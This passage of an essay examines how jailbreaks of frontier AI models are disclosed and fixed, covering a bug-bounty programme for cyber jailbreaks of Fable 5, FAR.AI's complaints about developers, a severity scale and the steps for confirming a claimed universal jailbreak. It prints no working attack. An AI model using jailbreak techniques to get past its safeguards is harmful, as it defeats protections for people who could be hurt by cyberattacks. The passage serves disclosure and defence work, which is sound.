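In ordinary software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately and gives the company a deadline, often 90 days, before publishing. The deadline gives the researcher some leverage, and the delay gives users time to install the fix. A hosted model is different because it runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can protect all users from a jailbreak at once. Until it does, anyone who reads a published jailbreak can try it within minutes. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

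When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. It also announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic promised to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was among the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. It gave no deadlines for less serious cases.

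In August 2026, Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay rewards for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others. In its experience, developers listen but still dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

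A shared scale could help with the first of these complaints, because the two sides would at least be arguing about the same four questions, but it would not determine who answers them. The developer knows its model best but has a commercial interest in a low rating, while a researcher hoping for a reward or publicity has an interest in a high one. An independent body could decide disputed cases, and CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute would have the necessary expertise.

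The discoverability axis may also give researchers an incentive to publish jailbreak techniques. A technique that a researcher keeps confidential scores 0 on that axis, which lowers its level, and a developer that sets priorities by level may then take longer to fix it. Publishing the technique would raise the score to the maximum and probably speed up the fix, but it would also help attackers. Developers could remove this incentive by setting the deadline for a fix as if the technique were about to become public, which would also be prudent because someone else may find it independently.

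### The July claim of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, weeks after Fable 5 returned, a claim of a universal jailbreak again raised the question of how to verify such reports. Public evidence does not confirm a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered one, though expert testers were still looking. At the end of July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that FAR.AI had found none either. Neither statement rules one out, because Anthropic wrote before the claim was made and FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

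To confirm such a claim, a tester has to reproduce the technique on the finished product, with its classifiers on, and try it on many requests its inventor did not choose. For Fable 5, the tester must also check which model replied, since an answer from the fallback, Opus 4.8, would mean the classifiers had worked. Finally, someone has to compare the answers with what weaker models and ordinary tools provide, because a technique that passes every other check could still be CJS-0 if it yields only what attackers can already get elsewhere.
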